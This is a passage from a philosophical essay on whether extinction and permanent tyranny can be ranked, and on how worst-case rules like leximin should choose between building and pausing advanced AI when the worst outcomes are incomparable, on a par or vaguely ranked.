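Parity is also hard to define. In earlier work Chang compared it to the distance between London and Glasgow, which has a size but does not favour either city. Carlson replies that the comparison fails because one outcome can have more value than another, whereas neither city can have more of the distance between them. Carlson defines parity using only "better than". An item $x$ is "almost better" than $y$ if $x$ is not better than $y$ but either everything better than $x$ is also better than $y$, or everything worse than $y$ is also worse than $x$. Two items are then on a par if neither is better than the other and there is some third item that is either better than one of them and almost better than the other, or worse than one of them while the other is almost better than it. Extinction in ten years would be on a par with tyranny if some later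 extinction were not better than tyranny but any improvement on it would be. Carlson takes no position on whether anything satisfies the definition.

Another account of parity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Wlodek Rabinowicz, says that two outcomes are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one to the other. This fits the catastrophes quite well, since one reasonable person might hope that humanity would survive even under tyranny, and another might prefer extinction. But *How It All Relates* concludes that the three ordinary relations can account for every comparison without parity, provided that people are sometimes ignorant of which one holds and that it is sometimes vague which one holds.

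The dispute between Raz and Chang does not affect leximin's tie-breaker. Leximin compares the second-worst outcomes only if the worst outcomes are equally bad, and extinction and tyranny are not equally bad, whether they are incomparable or on a par. Neither is worse than the other, so leximin cannot choose by the worst outcomes either.

### Could one of them simply be worse?

Someone who finds neither catastrophe worse might just not see which one is worse. The philosopher Donald Regan takes this view of hard comparisons in general. According to Raleigh, Regan thinks a fully rational person would never be justified in making the argument's three judgments together, and should conclude only that it is uncertain which relation holds.

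Chang calls this objection simple but powerful, and answers it with cases in which ignorance seems unlikely. Suppose a cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse to you than a cup of jasmine tea, and a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. You are the authority on how drinks taste to you, so you don't seem to be missing any fact about which tastes better. In another case, a philosophy department compares the written work of two candidates, Aye and Bea. After reading everything, consulting experts around the world and arguing at length, the committee concludes that neither candidate has shown more talent. Chang says the committee has positive evidence that neither is better, not just a lack of evidence that one is.

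These replies don't carry over easily to catastrophes. Nobody is an authority on how bad extinction is in the way that a drinker is an authority on the taste of tea, and nobody has a complete file like the committee's. We can remove doubt about what would happen by stipulating the facts, as the example of extinction and tyranny does, but we can still doubt how much each fact matters, which is where Regan would expect people to be uncertain.

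Chang has a second version of the argument that does not depend on judging any particular pair. Applied to catastrophes, it assumes that adding one good year before extinction cannot change extinction from worse than tyranny to better than it. Suppose that extinction tomorrow would be worse than the tyranny, and extinction after a million good years would be better. (Anyone who already thinks extinction tomorrow is the lesser evil can imagine a milder regime.) If we add the good years one at a time, there must be some number, $n$, such that extinction after $n$ years is neither worse nor better than tyranny. If it were equally bad, extinction half a year later would be better than tyranny and extinction half a year earlier would be worse. Those two extinctions are only one year apart, which contradicts the assumption. So extinction after $n$ years is not better than tyranny, not worse and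 not equally bad.

This version does not require us to say where $n$ lies, so our ignorance about particular catastrophes does not undermine it. But it does require the assumption about single years, which a totalist would reject. If we compare catastrophes by total welfare, the ranking has to change at some exact point, down to the minute. Calling the assumption obvious therefore more or less amounts to calling totalism false, and totalists will want an argument for that.

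### Giving up the principle about equals

Raleigh accepts the three judgments for the sake of argument but questions what follows. Decision theorists normally make two assumptions. The first, completeness, is that for any two options, either one is better or they are equal. The second is that anything better than one of two equal options is also better than the other. The three judgments can't all be true if both assumptions are. Chang and Raz keep the second assumption and conclude that some pairs are neither ranked nor equal. But someone could just as well keep completeness and reject the second assumption. Extinction in ten years and tyranny would then be equally bad, and extinction in thirteen years would be better than extinction in ten without being better than tyranny. Raleigh concludes that the small-improvement argument has no force against completeness until somebody gives an independent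 reason for preferring the second assumption.

Messerli and Reuter claim to derive the conclusion without any such principle. They suppose that A equals B, substitute one for the other, and reach a contradiction. Raleigh replies that this treats "equally good" as if it meant "identical". The Morning Star and the Evening Star are the same planet, so whatever is bigger than one is bigger than the other. But two catastrophes of equal value are still distinct, and whether we can swap them in every comparison is the point in dispute.

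Raleigh's alternative is a serious problem for people who want to prove that incomparability exists, but it gives little help to a defender of leximin. Leximin's tie-breaker needs an exact tie, which any improvement to either outcome would break. If extinction and tyranny still count as "equal" after three years of good life are added to one of them, they are equal in a looser sense that leximin doesn't use.

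Johan Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza raised a different difficulty in 2010, questioning whether anyone can be justified in believing all the premises at once. As Espinoza's thesis, *Comparing values*, summarises the argument, there may be reasons to believe each premise, but the reasons conflict, so they do not add up to a reason to believe the premises together. Raleigh's alternative suggests one way this could happen. The more convinced we are that a rational person could make the three judgments about extinction and tyranny, the more the case looks like a counterexample to the principle about equals, at least if we began by thinking that every pair is ranked or equal. Evidence for one premise then counts against another. *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) replies that changing one of the premises removes the conflict. Even if that reply works, the judgments must be ones that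 people would still make after careful thought, and it helps to know how firmly people make them to begin with.

### Lawyers, artists and two extra holidays

Messerli and Reuter asked 99 people recruited online to compare a successful career as a lawyer with a successful career as an artist, and 97 others to compare legal careers at two similar firms. Both groups then considered the same choice with two additional holidays for one of the options. Of the 42 people who had found neither the lawyer's nor the artist's career better, 33 (79%) still found neither better after the holidays were added. Of the 92 who had found neither firm better, only 9 (10%) still did, and most of the rest chose the firm with the holidays. The pattern was weaker in a second study, which compared going out with friends and doing sports. After a small incentive was added, 60% of those who had been undecided stayed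 undecided, whereas 77% of those undecided between two fitness clubs chose the improved one.

Many people therefore do distinguish a hard comparison from a tie, as the argument requires, but there is less support for the full set of judgments it needs. Messerli and Reuter also asked whether a legal career with two extra holidays was better than the same career without them. Of the 33 people who had stayed undecided, 20 said it was, which is not significantly more than half. So only about a fifth of the original 99 people made all three judgments. Most of the others had preferred one of the careers from the start.

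It is odd to deny that more holidays make a job better, and a follow-up suggests why some people do. Reuter and Messerli (2017), in *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, asked 151 people to name two drinks, two events or two courses of study between which they could not decide, and then offered a 5% discount on one. Among those who remained undecided, 17 of 29 said that the discounted course was better than the same course at full price, but only 6 of 21 said this about drinks and 3 of 14 about events. Reuter and Messerli take this to show that the importance of a choice affects people's answers. But when they asked 103 other people only the question about the discount, between 85% and 91% in each group preferred the discounted option. Many participants in the main study seem to have got used to answering "neither better nor worse".

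That makes the judgment that A+ is better than A look safe. It also casts some doubt on the judgment that A+ is not better than B, because people asked about that may have been repeating an earlier answer out of habit too. Habit could have inflated the 79%, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because people comparing two law firms answered the same sequence of questions, and nearly all of them changed their answer when one firm offered more holidays.

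Messerli and Reuter also tested whether people treat hard comparisons as incomparable. They asked 71 people who were undecided between being a lawyer and being an architect how many extra holidays would make them choose one career over the other. The average answer was about nine. They reasoned that if the careers were strictly incomparable, people would be choosing only for the sake of the holidays, so those who cared more about holidays would need fewer. They found almost no correlation between the two (−0.07) and concluded that people treat the careers as roughly comparable, which fits parity better than Raz's view. This evidence is weak, because the absence of a correlation among 71 people could have many causes, and the answer scale ran from 0 to 21 holidays, so nobody could reply that no number would be enough.

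None of these participants compared catastrophes. Choosing a career depends partly on what suits you, and a person can be undecided about that without believing that neither career is better. But someone who says that extinction is neither better nor worse than tyranny is making a claim about how bad each would be for everyone.

### Do people feel differences between catastrophes?

Perhaps three more years of good life seem not to settle the matter only because people cannot grasp how much that adds up to across the whole world. The total is 24 billion years of life, as many as 600 million people would lose if they died today with 40 years left each. "Three more years" sounds small next to a tyranny that never ends, and the intuition might change if people heard the same improvement described as a number of lives.

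The closest experimental evidence is in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), which adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. Choosing the second difference means regarding extinction as uniquely bad, since survivors could rebuild after the 80% catastrophe. Other participants read versions in which the victims were zebras, the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them, the text mentioned the long-term consequences, or humanity, if it survived, would have a very long and much happier future.

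| Version | British sample | US sample | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | not tested |
| People cannot have children | 47% | 29% | not tested |
| People die, long-term consequences pointed out | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| People die, survival leads to a very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

*Share of those who ranked the outcomes as expected who found extinction uniquely bad, from Schubert and colleagues.*

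The low figures in the first row don't show that people are numb to large numbers. In the British sample, 83% of those who read the unaltered version ranked 100% dying as worst and no catastrophe as best, so they noticed that losing the last fifth of humanity made the outcome worse. Anyone who counts only deaths should say that the first difference is greater, because it is four times as large. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate death and suffering and neglect the long-term consequences. Pointing out those consequences roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, and promising a very good future raised it to about three-quarters.

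This matters for the judgment that neither extinction nor tyranny is worse. Someone who thinks first of the people who would die will probably find extinction worse, and someone who thinks first of endless generations living in fear may find tyranny worse. Someone whose attention shifts between the two could report that neither is worse without weighing them together. The small-improvement argument depends on the judgment of someone who has considered everything together, as the committee did when it compared Aye and Bea. The experiments give little reason to think that people who answer quickly about extinction have done this.

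When two extinctions differ only in date, we can see that the later one is less bad without any sense of how much three extra years are worth. When we compare extinction with tyranny, the size of the improvement matters, because we have to weigh it against everything else that differs between the outcomes. A person with no feeling for the size of 24 billion years of life would therefore give just the answers that the argument predicts. This weakens one defense of the argument, which is that people do register the three years because the improvement settles the comparison between two extinctions, much as the two holidays settled the choice between law firms but not between law and art.

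So a failure to feel small differences could explain the intuition about extinction and tyranny, and nobody has yet ruled this out for catastrophes. But this would not show that the two are tied. If extinction in ten years were exactly as bad as tyranny, one more good day before the end would make extinction less bad, and one more day of freedom before the regime took over would make tyranny less bad. People who could not feel a difference of three years would miss both changes, but they would also miss them if one catastrophe had been somewhat worse all along. An exact tie is only one of many possibilities that would seem the same to them. If one catastrophe is slightly worse, leximin selects an option on the basis of a difference that nobody can detect.

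## What should a worst-case rule say when the worst cases are unranked?

Suppose the worst outcome of Build is human extinction in ten years, the worst outcome of Pause is permanent tyranny, and the two are unranked. The second-worst outcomes are −20 for Build and −60 for Pause. Leximin cannot choose by the worst outcomes, and it compares the second-worst only when the worst are exactly tied. So neither Build's forty-point advantage nor any other difference between the options decides the choice.

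Maximin has a similar problem. Maskin's definition requires the selected option's worst outcome to be at least as good as that of every other option. If the worst outcomes are unranked, neither option passes this test, so someone who applies the definition literally is not allowed to choose either.

An option may not have a single worst outcome. If building could end in extinction or tyranny, and these are unranked, nothing on Build's list is worse than either, and there is no fact about which to compare with Pause's worst case. But even when each option has only one such catastrophe on its list, a defender of leximin has to add something to the rule.

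### Permitting any option that nothing beats

One repair is to ask less of a choice. The economist Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other option, and maximal if no other option is better. With $\succeq$ for "at least as good as" and $\succ$ for "better than",

$$x \text{ is optimal if } x \succeq y \text{ for every } y; \qquad x \text{ is maximal if } y \succ x \text{ for no } y.$$

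If every pair is ranked or tied, the two standards select the same options. They can differ when a pair is unranked, since both members can then be maximal although neither is optimal.

In Sen's example, a terrorist group threatens both to destroy the ancient city of Nineveh, without killing anyone, and to kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf can prevent only one. Sen thinks that Ashraf could reason as far as anyone can and still not conclude that one event is worse or that they are equally bad. It would then be reasonable to prevent either one. Ashraf could still rank many other pairs, and might be sure that losing Nineveh is less bad than losing all of Syria.

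To apply this to leximin, let one option beat another if its outcome is better at the first place where their lists, read from worst to best, are not exactly tied. A person may choose any option that no other option beats, so Build and Pause are both permissible. The rule still excludes some options. Suppose a second version of Pause could end in exactly the same tyranny but has a second-worst outcome of −70 instead of −60. The first version beats the second, so nobody may choose the second. As long as each option's own outcomes are ordered, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Options therefore cannot beat each other in a circle, and a finite set always contains at least one option that no other beats.

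The rule's drawback is that it permits a lot. A person may choose Pause even if all its outcomes except the worst are far worse than Build's, because the comparison stops at the worst case. Someone who already doubts that the worst case deserves absolute priority will find this hard to accept.

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, separates two reasons why a pair might be unranked. The incompleteness is "assertive" if it would remain after all the reasoning and evidence, and "tentative" if more of either could remove it. In both cases a person may have to act without a ranking, which Sen calls "decisional inescapability". Sen illustrates the tentative kind with Buridan's ass, the donkey of philosophical legend that starved between two haystacks. One haystack was probably better, but the ass couldn't tell which, and eating from either would have been better than starving. AI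 development continues until somebody stops it, so a government that waits for a ranking of the two catastrophes has in effect chosen to build.

Chang would not always permit both options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang holds that a choice is objectively rational only because of some positive relation between the options. A person can therefore be justified in choosing either extinction or tyranny if the two are on a par, but neither choice is objectively rational if they are incomparable. So the dispute between Raz and Chang matters here, although it made no difference to leximin's tie-breaker. Raz replies that incomparable options still give us reasons to choose each of them, and that a choice supported by reasons needs no further justification. This seems the better view for someone who cannot avoid both options, since Chang's view would leave that person with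 no rational choice if the options were incomparable. Chang's supporters can answer that incomparable pairs are rare and that most hard cases involve parity.

### Treating unranked as tied

A defender of leximin might treat unranked worst outcomes as tied and compare the second-worst outcomes instead. In the example, Build would then win by forty points. This method works for two options but can fail for three.

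Let X be a policy of building quickly, X+ a policy of building with precautions, and Y a pause. In the worst case, the precautions would delay extinction by three years, but they would make the second-worst outcome worse. The numbers are again stipulated.

| Option | Worst outcome | Second-worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| X | extinction in ten years | −30 |
| Y | permanent tyranny | −40 |
| X+ | extinction in thirteen years | −50 |

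The tyranny is unranked against both extinctions, and the later extinction is slightly less bad than the earlier one. We can now compare the options in pairs.

1. The worst outcomes of X and Y are unranked, so we treat them as tied. X beats Y, because −30 is better than −40.
2. The worst outcomes of Y and X+ are unranked too. Y beats X+, because −40 is better than −50.
3. The worst outcomes of X+ and X are ranked. X+ beats X, because extinction in thirteen years is less bad than extinction in ten, and the second-worst outcomes don't count.

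Each option ranks below one of the others, so anyone choosing among all three must pick one that is inferior to another. Choosing between two at a time doesn't avoid the problem. Someone who starts with X should give up something small to switch to X+, then do the same to switch to Y and again to return to X, ending up with the original policy and three small losses. Two ways of pausing and one way of building could form the same cycle.

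Exact ties cannot produce this circle. If the worst outcomes of X and X+ were both exactly as bad as Y's, they would be as bad as each other, and the third comparison could not have gone as it did. But two outcomes can both be unranked against a third and still be ranked against each other. Tolerance bands can produce a circle for a similar reason, since two outcomes can both be nearly tied with a third without being nearly tied with each other.

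One could combine the two repairs by first removing every option that another beats under the strict rule, then comparing the second-worst outcomes of the rest. In the example, X+ removes X, and Y then wins because its second-worst outcome is −40 and that of X+ is −50. Without X+, both X and Y would remain, and X would win by −30 to −40. Adding X+ therefore changes the choice from X to Y, even though X+ is not chosen. This violates Maskin's requirement that selections be consistent as options are added or removed. A defender could say that building quickly was acceptable only as long as there was no safer way to build. That is not absurd, but it would let people who favour a pause get one by proposing a slightly safer way of building that they have no intention of supporting.

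A rule that permits any unbeaten option avoids both problems. With all three policies available, it permits Y and X+, and without X+, it permits X and Y. Adding or removing an option that doesn't beat Y never changes whether Y is permitted.

### What a small advantage can settle

Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, describes a collector, Mira, who loves marbles and matchsticks for different reasons. If someone offers her four matchsticks for two marbles, she prefers neither trading nor keeping her marbles, and a fifth matchstick doesn't change that. *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences* (2022) attributes this pattern to a person having no settled rate for trading one kind of benefit against another.

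When two options are exactly tied, the considerations on each side balance, so any improvement to one makes it the better option. Unranked options have no such balance, so a small improvement to one may not settle the comparison. A large enough improvement still can, as when Mira happily gives up one matchstick for a hundred marbles. Some improvements plainly settle a comparison and others plainly don't, but it may be impossible to say where the line between them falls.

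Suppose a pause would make electricity slightly cheaper whatever else happened. If extinction and tyranny were exactly tied, the saving would make the worst case of Pause slightly less bad, and leximin would select Pause for that reason alone. It seems absurd for the price of electricity to decide between extinction and tyranny. If the two catastrophes are unranked, a person can accept that the saving is real and still deny that it decides the choice. The same is true of a small convenience that building would bring.

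A benefit that arrives only if things go well has even less influence on a worst-case rule, because it doesn't change the worst outcome. But minor benefits can still make one version of a policy better than another, so a pause with cheaper electricity beats an otherwise identical pause without it.

### Picking, committing and keeping a way back

Sen says that when several options are unbeaten, reasoning alone cannot guide us to one of them. One way to proceed is what the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called "picking". According to Sunstein's summary of their account in *Picking vs. Choosing*, we pick when our preferences are symmetrical and we decide without a reason, whereas we choose when differences in our preferences determine what we take. Someone who takes one of several identical sweets from a bowl is picking. Sunstein adds that it sometimes makes sense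 for government officials to pick.

This definition fits exact ties better than unranked pairs. A person who cannot rank extinction and tyranny is not indifferent between them in the way we are between identical sweets. *The Concept of Picking* has a broader account, on which people pick whenever reasons fail to single out one option and some process unrelated to reasons determines the choice. That account would cover a choice between two unranked catastrophes.

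In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit points out that picking need not be trivial, but treats big, irrevocable decisions as a separate kind. A person who "opts" consciously makes a decision that will change who they are and that they cannot take back, and the rejected alternative keeps a "shadow presence" in how they later understand their life. Ullmann-Margalit considers only personal decisions of this kind and sets aside those that officials make for others, such as a statesman's decision to go to war. The choice between building and pausing advanced AI is a decision of the sort she sets aside. Someone who picks a sweet owes nobody an explanation, but the people who have to live with a government's decision may reasonably ask why it went against them, and "we had no reason" is a poor answer even if it is true.

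A government in that position could hold a vote, which would also provide some of the democratic consent Häggström asks for. A vote would give those who lost a reason to accept the result, though it would not show which catastrophe is worse. Public discussion might also narrow the options. Sen notes that Adam Smith, Condorcet and Mary Wollstonecraft could agree that slavery must end without agreeing on what a perfectly just society would be. People who cannot rank building and pausing might similarly agree that some ways of building, and some ways of pausing, are worse than others.

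Chang offers an alternative to picking. When two options are on a par and the "given" reasons, those supplied by the facts, don't settle the choice, a person can create a new reason by committing to one of them. Someone who commits to a career in law, when music would have been just as reasonable, then has a new reason to stay in law. This is plausible for careers, partly because it is the person's own life and partly because caring about the work makes it go better. A government's commitment to a pause would not make tyranny any less bad for the people living under it. The commitment could still be useful, because a pause that starts and stops every year may achieve little, and other countries are more likely to join one they expect to last. But these are ordinary given reasons, and they might have affected the choice before the government committed to anything.

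Extinction and permanent tyranny are equally irreversible, so reversibility can only help in choosing between the steps that lead to them. A government can lift a pause, whereas people may be unable to regain control of an AI system once they have lost it. But the institutions that enforce a pause may be hard to dismantle, and any deaths during it that more advanced medicine might have prevented are permanent. Reversibility therefore favours a short pause with limited enforcement powers more clearly than it favours pausing in general. It matters most if the incompleteness is tentative, because people could use the extra time to work out a ranking. If the incompleteness is assertive, there is no ranking to find, although people may still learn that one of the catastrophes was never a credible outcome.

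If we use reversibility in this way, the order of the steps matters. Suppose X is easier to reverse than Y, and Y is easier to reverse than X+. Using reversibility to settle each unranked pair separately then brings back the circle. Removing the beaten options first prevents this, but then the choice can again depend on whether somebody proposes X+.

Critics of incomplete preferences object that a person who may choose either of two unranked options is open to exploitation. Suppose a government pauses, and is later offered a slightly worse way of building than the one it turned down. This is still unranked with the pause, so the government may switch to it. It may then switch to a slightly worse pause, and would pay to return to the original one. The standard reply is that the government may make these switches but need not, whereas someone who treats unranked options as tied has to make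 them all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Broome thinks that choosing law over music also means choosing law over any lesser musical career, so a person should refuse the lesser career later unless they disown the first choice. A commitment of Chang's kind would have the same effect. Bradley's *Pick the sugar* also argues that people with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time, and Francis and Gustafsson's *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) notes that the exploitation arguments against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against circular preferences.

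### Hare's puzzle

*Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) raised a puzzle now known as opaque sweetening. Many philosophers respond that a small improvement can decide between two options even if it doesn't decide between any of the outcomes that the person might actually have to compare. Suppose two research programmes, L and L+, could each end in either of two equally likely catastrophes, depending on some unknown fact about how AI systems develop.

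| Programme | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| L | extinction in ten years | tyranny |
| L+ | tyranny, three years later | extinction in thirteen years |

Each catastrophe comes after three more good years under L+ than under L. These delays are the "sweetening", and neither is enough to rank an extinction against a tyranny.

The argument for choosing L+ uses a third programme, L\*, which swaps the outcomes of L+ between the two states. L\* leads to the later extinction in the first state and the later tyranny in the second, so it is better than L in either state. L\* and L+ give the same chances of the same outcomes, and nobody has a reason to care which state goes with which catastrophe, so L+ must also be better than L.

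The argument for permitting L proceeds state by state. In the first state, L+ brings tyranny and L brings extinction, and in the second the outcomes are reversed. L+ is not an improvement in either state, so a person can be certain in advance that it will not turn out better. Lederman quotes Miriam Schoenfield's complaint that a requirement to choose L+ goes beyond "what we actually care about: the achievement of value".

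Hare favours L+, and so do Francis and Gustafsson. They first argue against the idea that you may always adopt an attitude you know you would have with full information. Suppose one gamble pays a bonus if a coin lands heads and another pays the same bonus if it lands tails. You should be indifferent between them now, even though you know you won't be once you have seen the coin. So you might be required to prefer L+ now, even if you know you would not prefer it once you knew the state.

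Their second reply concerns people who count a state as neutral whenever neither outcome in it is better. Take three equally likely states and three gambles that yield (A+, B, A), (A, A+, B) and (B, A, A+), where A+ is better than A and B is unranked with both. The first gamble is better than the second in the first state, and the other two states count as neutral, so the first gamble counts as better overall. By the same reasoning, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. This is another form of the circle of X, Y and X+, with the same source. The circle does not refute someone who claims only that choosing L is permissible, without counting unranked states as neutral, but it removes one natural explanation of why L is permissible.

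Francis and Gustafsson also explain what makes L+ better. In their example, a coin decides whether you become a lawyer or a poet, and a second gamble swaps the careers between heads and tails and adds a dollar to each salary. Both gambles offer the same prospect of fulfilment, but the second offers slightly more money. Likewise, L and L+ give humanity the same chance of ending and the same chance of losing its freedom, but L+ adds three good years in either case, so we never have to weigh survival against freedom. This seems to me the most convincing consideration in the debate, and *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) reaches the same conclusion. But the matter is not settled, because *Hard Choices Made Harder* shows that a handful of plausible constraints on how to decide in such cases cannot all hold.

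Someone who has no probabilities can also argue for L+. Two of Maskin's requirements are that relabelling the states makes no difference and that choices respect dominance. Relabelling turns L+ into L\*, and L\* dominates L. A worst-case reasoner who accepts both requirements should therefore prefer L+ to L, even though L has no single worst outcome for leximin to start from.

So a minor side benefit of building, such as cheaper electricity, cannot settle the choice if building risks only extinction and pausing risks only tyranny. But building could also lead to tyranny, and a pause that developers evade could also lead to extinction. If both policies carried the same chance of each catastrophe, though in different circumstances, a small benefit that came with every outcome of one policy would be a good reason to choose it. In practice the chances are unlikely to match exactly, and where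 they differ, the choice again involves a trade-off between survival and freedom.

Lederman agrees that a person should choose L+, but presents a harder case. Mira can play a game decided by a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and if tails, she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. She prefers neither result to what she has. But on average the game brings her one extra matchstick and one extra marble, which she would gladly accept as a gift. Reversing the states doesn't help here, because she still wouldn't prefer the result in either state to what she has.

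Suppose Mira is neutral about risk and values each additional marble or matchstick as much as the last. Lederman derives a preference for the game in three steps.

1. An even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks is as good to her as what she has, and so is an even chance of gaining or losing four marbles. A four-sided die that gives each of these four results an equal chance should then also be as good as what she has.
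2. Now improve the die roll. When she loses four matchsticks she also gains four marbles, and when she loses four marbles she also gains four matchsticks. She should prefer this to what she has.
3. Two results of the improved roll bring four marbles and an average loss of two matchsticks. The other two bring four matchsticks and an average loss of two marbles. The roll should therefore be as good to her as the original game, and she should prefer the game too.

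The first and third steps use Independence, the principle that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, does not change which is better. The conclusion conflicts with what Lederman calls Negative Dominance, the principle that a person should prefer one gamble to another only if they prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. Lederman finds both principles attractive and does not decide which to give up. Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance. They compare a job paying $160,000 with 35 days of holiday to an even chance of a job paying $100,000 with 55 days or one paying $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is worse on both counts. Someone could sensibly prefer the first job to the gamble without preferring it to either of the other two jobs.

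If they are right, one policy could still rank above the other even if every outcome of building is unranked with every outcome of pausing, because it could be better on average in each respect that matters. But the averages depend on probabilities, and people turn to worst-case rules mainly because they don't have probabilities they trust.

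## Could it be vague which catastrophe is worse?

If someone has thought hard about extinction and tyranny and still cannot call either one worse, the reason may be that "worse than" is vague and this pair is a borderline case, with no determinate answer to which is worse. This explanation doesn't require a gap in the ranking or a fourth relation such as parity. The two catastrophes might still be ranked on every way of making "worse" precise, which would change how leximin applies to them.

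### Where the vagueness comes from

A vague word can have a precise comparative. Nobody can say exactly how many centimetres make a person tall, but of any two people, either one is taller or they are the same height. Constantinescu (2016), in *Vague Comparisons*, contrasts "taller than" with "balder than". In the late 1920s Gandhi had short, thin hair spread evenly over his scalp, while Churchill had thicker hair and bare patches. Both were bald, but it is indeterminate who was balder.

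Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* traces most hard comparisons to vague "exchange rates" of this kind. In one example, a traveller is choosing between a cheap beach holiday in Florida and an expensive trip to see polar bears in Manitoba. Manitoba might be better if price has half the weight of adventure, and Florida if it has six-tenths. If nothing determines which weight is correct, it is indeterminate which holiday is better.

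John Broome, the best-known defender of the vagueness view, restates it in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022). He uses supervaluation, a theory on which a vague expression has many sharpenings, each an admissible way of making it precise. A statement is determinately true if it is true on every sharpening, determinately false if false on every one, and otherwise indeterminate.

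Suppose that each sharpening of "worse" (each way of making the word precise) sets a number of good years, $k$, after which extinction would be exactly as bad as permanent tyranny, and that $k$ can be anything from 5 to 50. Extinction in ten years is then worse than the tyranny on sharpenings where $k$ is above 10, and less bad where $k$ is below 10. Postponing extinction to year thirteen reverses the ranking only where $k$ is between 10 and 13, so it remains indeterminate which catastrophe is worse.

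So someone who holds the vagueness view can explain the judgments behind the small-improvement argument without accepting its conclusion. The argument relies on the premise that neither catastrophe is worse, but they accept only that neither is *determinately* worse. One catastrophe is worse, or the two are exactly equal, on every sharpening. It is therefore determinate that one of the three ordinary relations holds, but not which one. Critics find it odd that an "either–or" statement could be true when none of its parts is true, and anyone who uses supervaluation has to accept this.

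Elson's main argument is that we need vagueness anyway to account for value words. A rich person who gives £5 a month to charity is stingy and a poor person who gives the same is not, so someone on the borderline of being rich is on the borderline of being stingy. If value words inherit vagueness in this way, and vagueness can explain hard comparisons, then anyone who believes in parity or incomparability, as Chang and Raz do, must give a reason to add a further relation. But this doesn't rule out that some hard cases involve more than vagueness.

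### Broome's collapsing principle

Broome has argued for the stronger claim that vagueness leaves no room for unranked pairs. The argument rests on the collapsing principle. For any property $F$ that comes in degrees, if $y$ is determinately not more $F$ than $x$, but it is not determinate that $x$ is not more $F$ than $y$, then $x$ is determinately more $F$ than $y$. For catastrophes, if we can rule out that the tyranny is less bad than some extinction, but cannot rule out that the extinction is less bad than the tyranny, then the extinction is less bad. Broome found it puzzling that one option could have the stronger claim to being better without being better.

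The argument then runs as follows, with extinction and tyranny in place of Broome's examples.

1. Suppose that extinction in year 20 is determinately unranked with the tyranny.
2. The range of dates for which this holds has no sharp end. At some later date, say year 40, it is indeterminate whether extinction is still unranked with the tyranny or already less bad.
3. Extinction in year 40 is less bad than extinction in year 20. If it were worse than the tyranny, extinction in year 20 would be worse than the tyranny too, contrary to the first step. So extinction in year 40 is determinately not worse than the tyranny.
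4. By the collapsing principle, extinction in year 40 is determinately less bad than the tyranny, which contradicts the second step.

Broome gives up the unranked range rather than accept that it has a sharp end, which is hard to believe. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, points out that even if every step is sound, the argument excludes only pairs that are determinately unranked. It may still be indeterminate whether a pair is unranked.

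Most of the criticism concerns the principle itself. Carlson gives a counterexample that convinces both Rabinowicz and Elson. In it, two philosophers, Alf and Beth, are equally good in every respect that clearly matters, but Alf is the better speaker. It is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher, though it certainly doesn't make anyone a worse one. So Beth is determinately not better than Alf, and it is indeterminate whether Alf is better than Beth or only equally good. The collapsing principle implies that Alf is determinately better, which seems wrong.

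Broome at first doubted that it could be indeterminate whether a feature contributes to value, but he now accepts that counterexamples from Carlson and Johan Gustafsson work. He finds one of Elson's even more convincing, though Gustafsson disputes it. In Elson's case, a traveller prefers any large country to any that is not, and has no other preference about size. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is a borderline case. The collapsing principle implies that France is determinately better than Ireland and determinately worse than China. But France can't be strictly between them, because on any sharpening of "large" it is either large, and exactly as good as China, or not large, and exactly as good as Ireland.

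*The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2022) gives another counterexample, in which someone is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue. At some moment it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue. The principle implies that the statue is then heavier than the original bronze and lighter than that bronze plus the crown, as if only some of the crown belonged to it. Constantinescu would probably say that the vague term here is "the statue", not "heavier than". That might save a narrower principle about vague comparatives, but Broome's principle covers any two things.

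A weaker principle, whose conclusion is only that $x$ is determinately either more $F$ than $y$ or equally $F$, avoids Elson's counterexample. It would still rule out determinately unranked pairs, but Broome sees no independent reason to believe it once the original principle has failed. Broome still thinks the collapsing principle may hold in ordinary cases, but now treats it as some evidence rather than proof.

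### Vagueness and parity together

Rabinowicz thinks that the weaker principle fails too, because it can be indeterminate whether one thing is better than another or unranked with it. Extinction in year 40 would be such a case if there is an unranked range and it is vague where that range ends. Anyone who agrees with Broome will deny that there is such a range, so the case is not an independent counterexample. But Rabinowicz also has a model in which unranked pairs and vagueness coexist without contradiction.

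The model extends Rabinowicz's account of parity, on which a person may reasonably prefer either of two outcomes that are on a par. One outcome is better than another if every permissible preference ordering ranks it higher. Two outcomes are equally good if every permissible ordering ranks them equally, and incomparable, in a strict sense, if every permissible ordering leaves them unranked relative to each other. These relations can be vague because it can be indeterminate which orderings are permissible.

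Rabinowicz applies the model to worlds with and without an extra person. It also fits a comparison of the tyranny, extinction in ten years and extinction in a hundred years. Suppose "permissible" has two sharpenings, a narrow one that allows three orderings and a wide one that allows five.

| Ordering, from least bad to worst | Permissible on the narrow sharpening | Permissible on the wide sharpening |
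|---|---|---|
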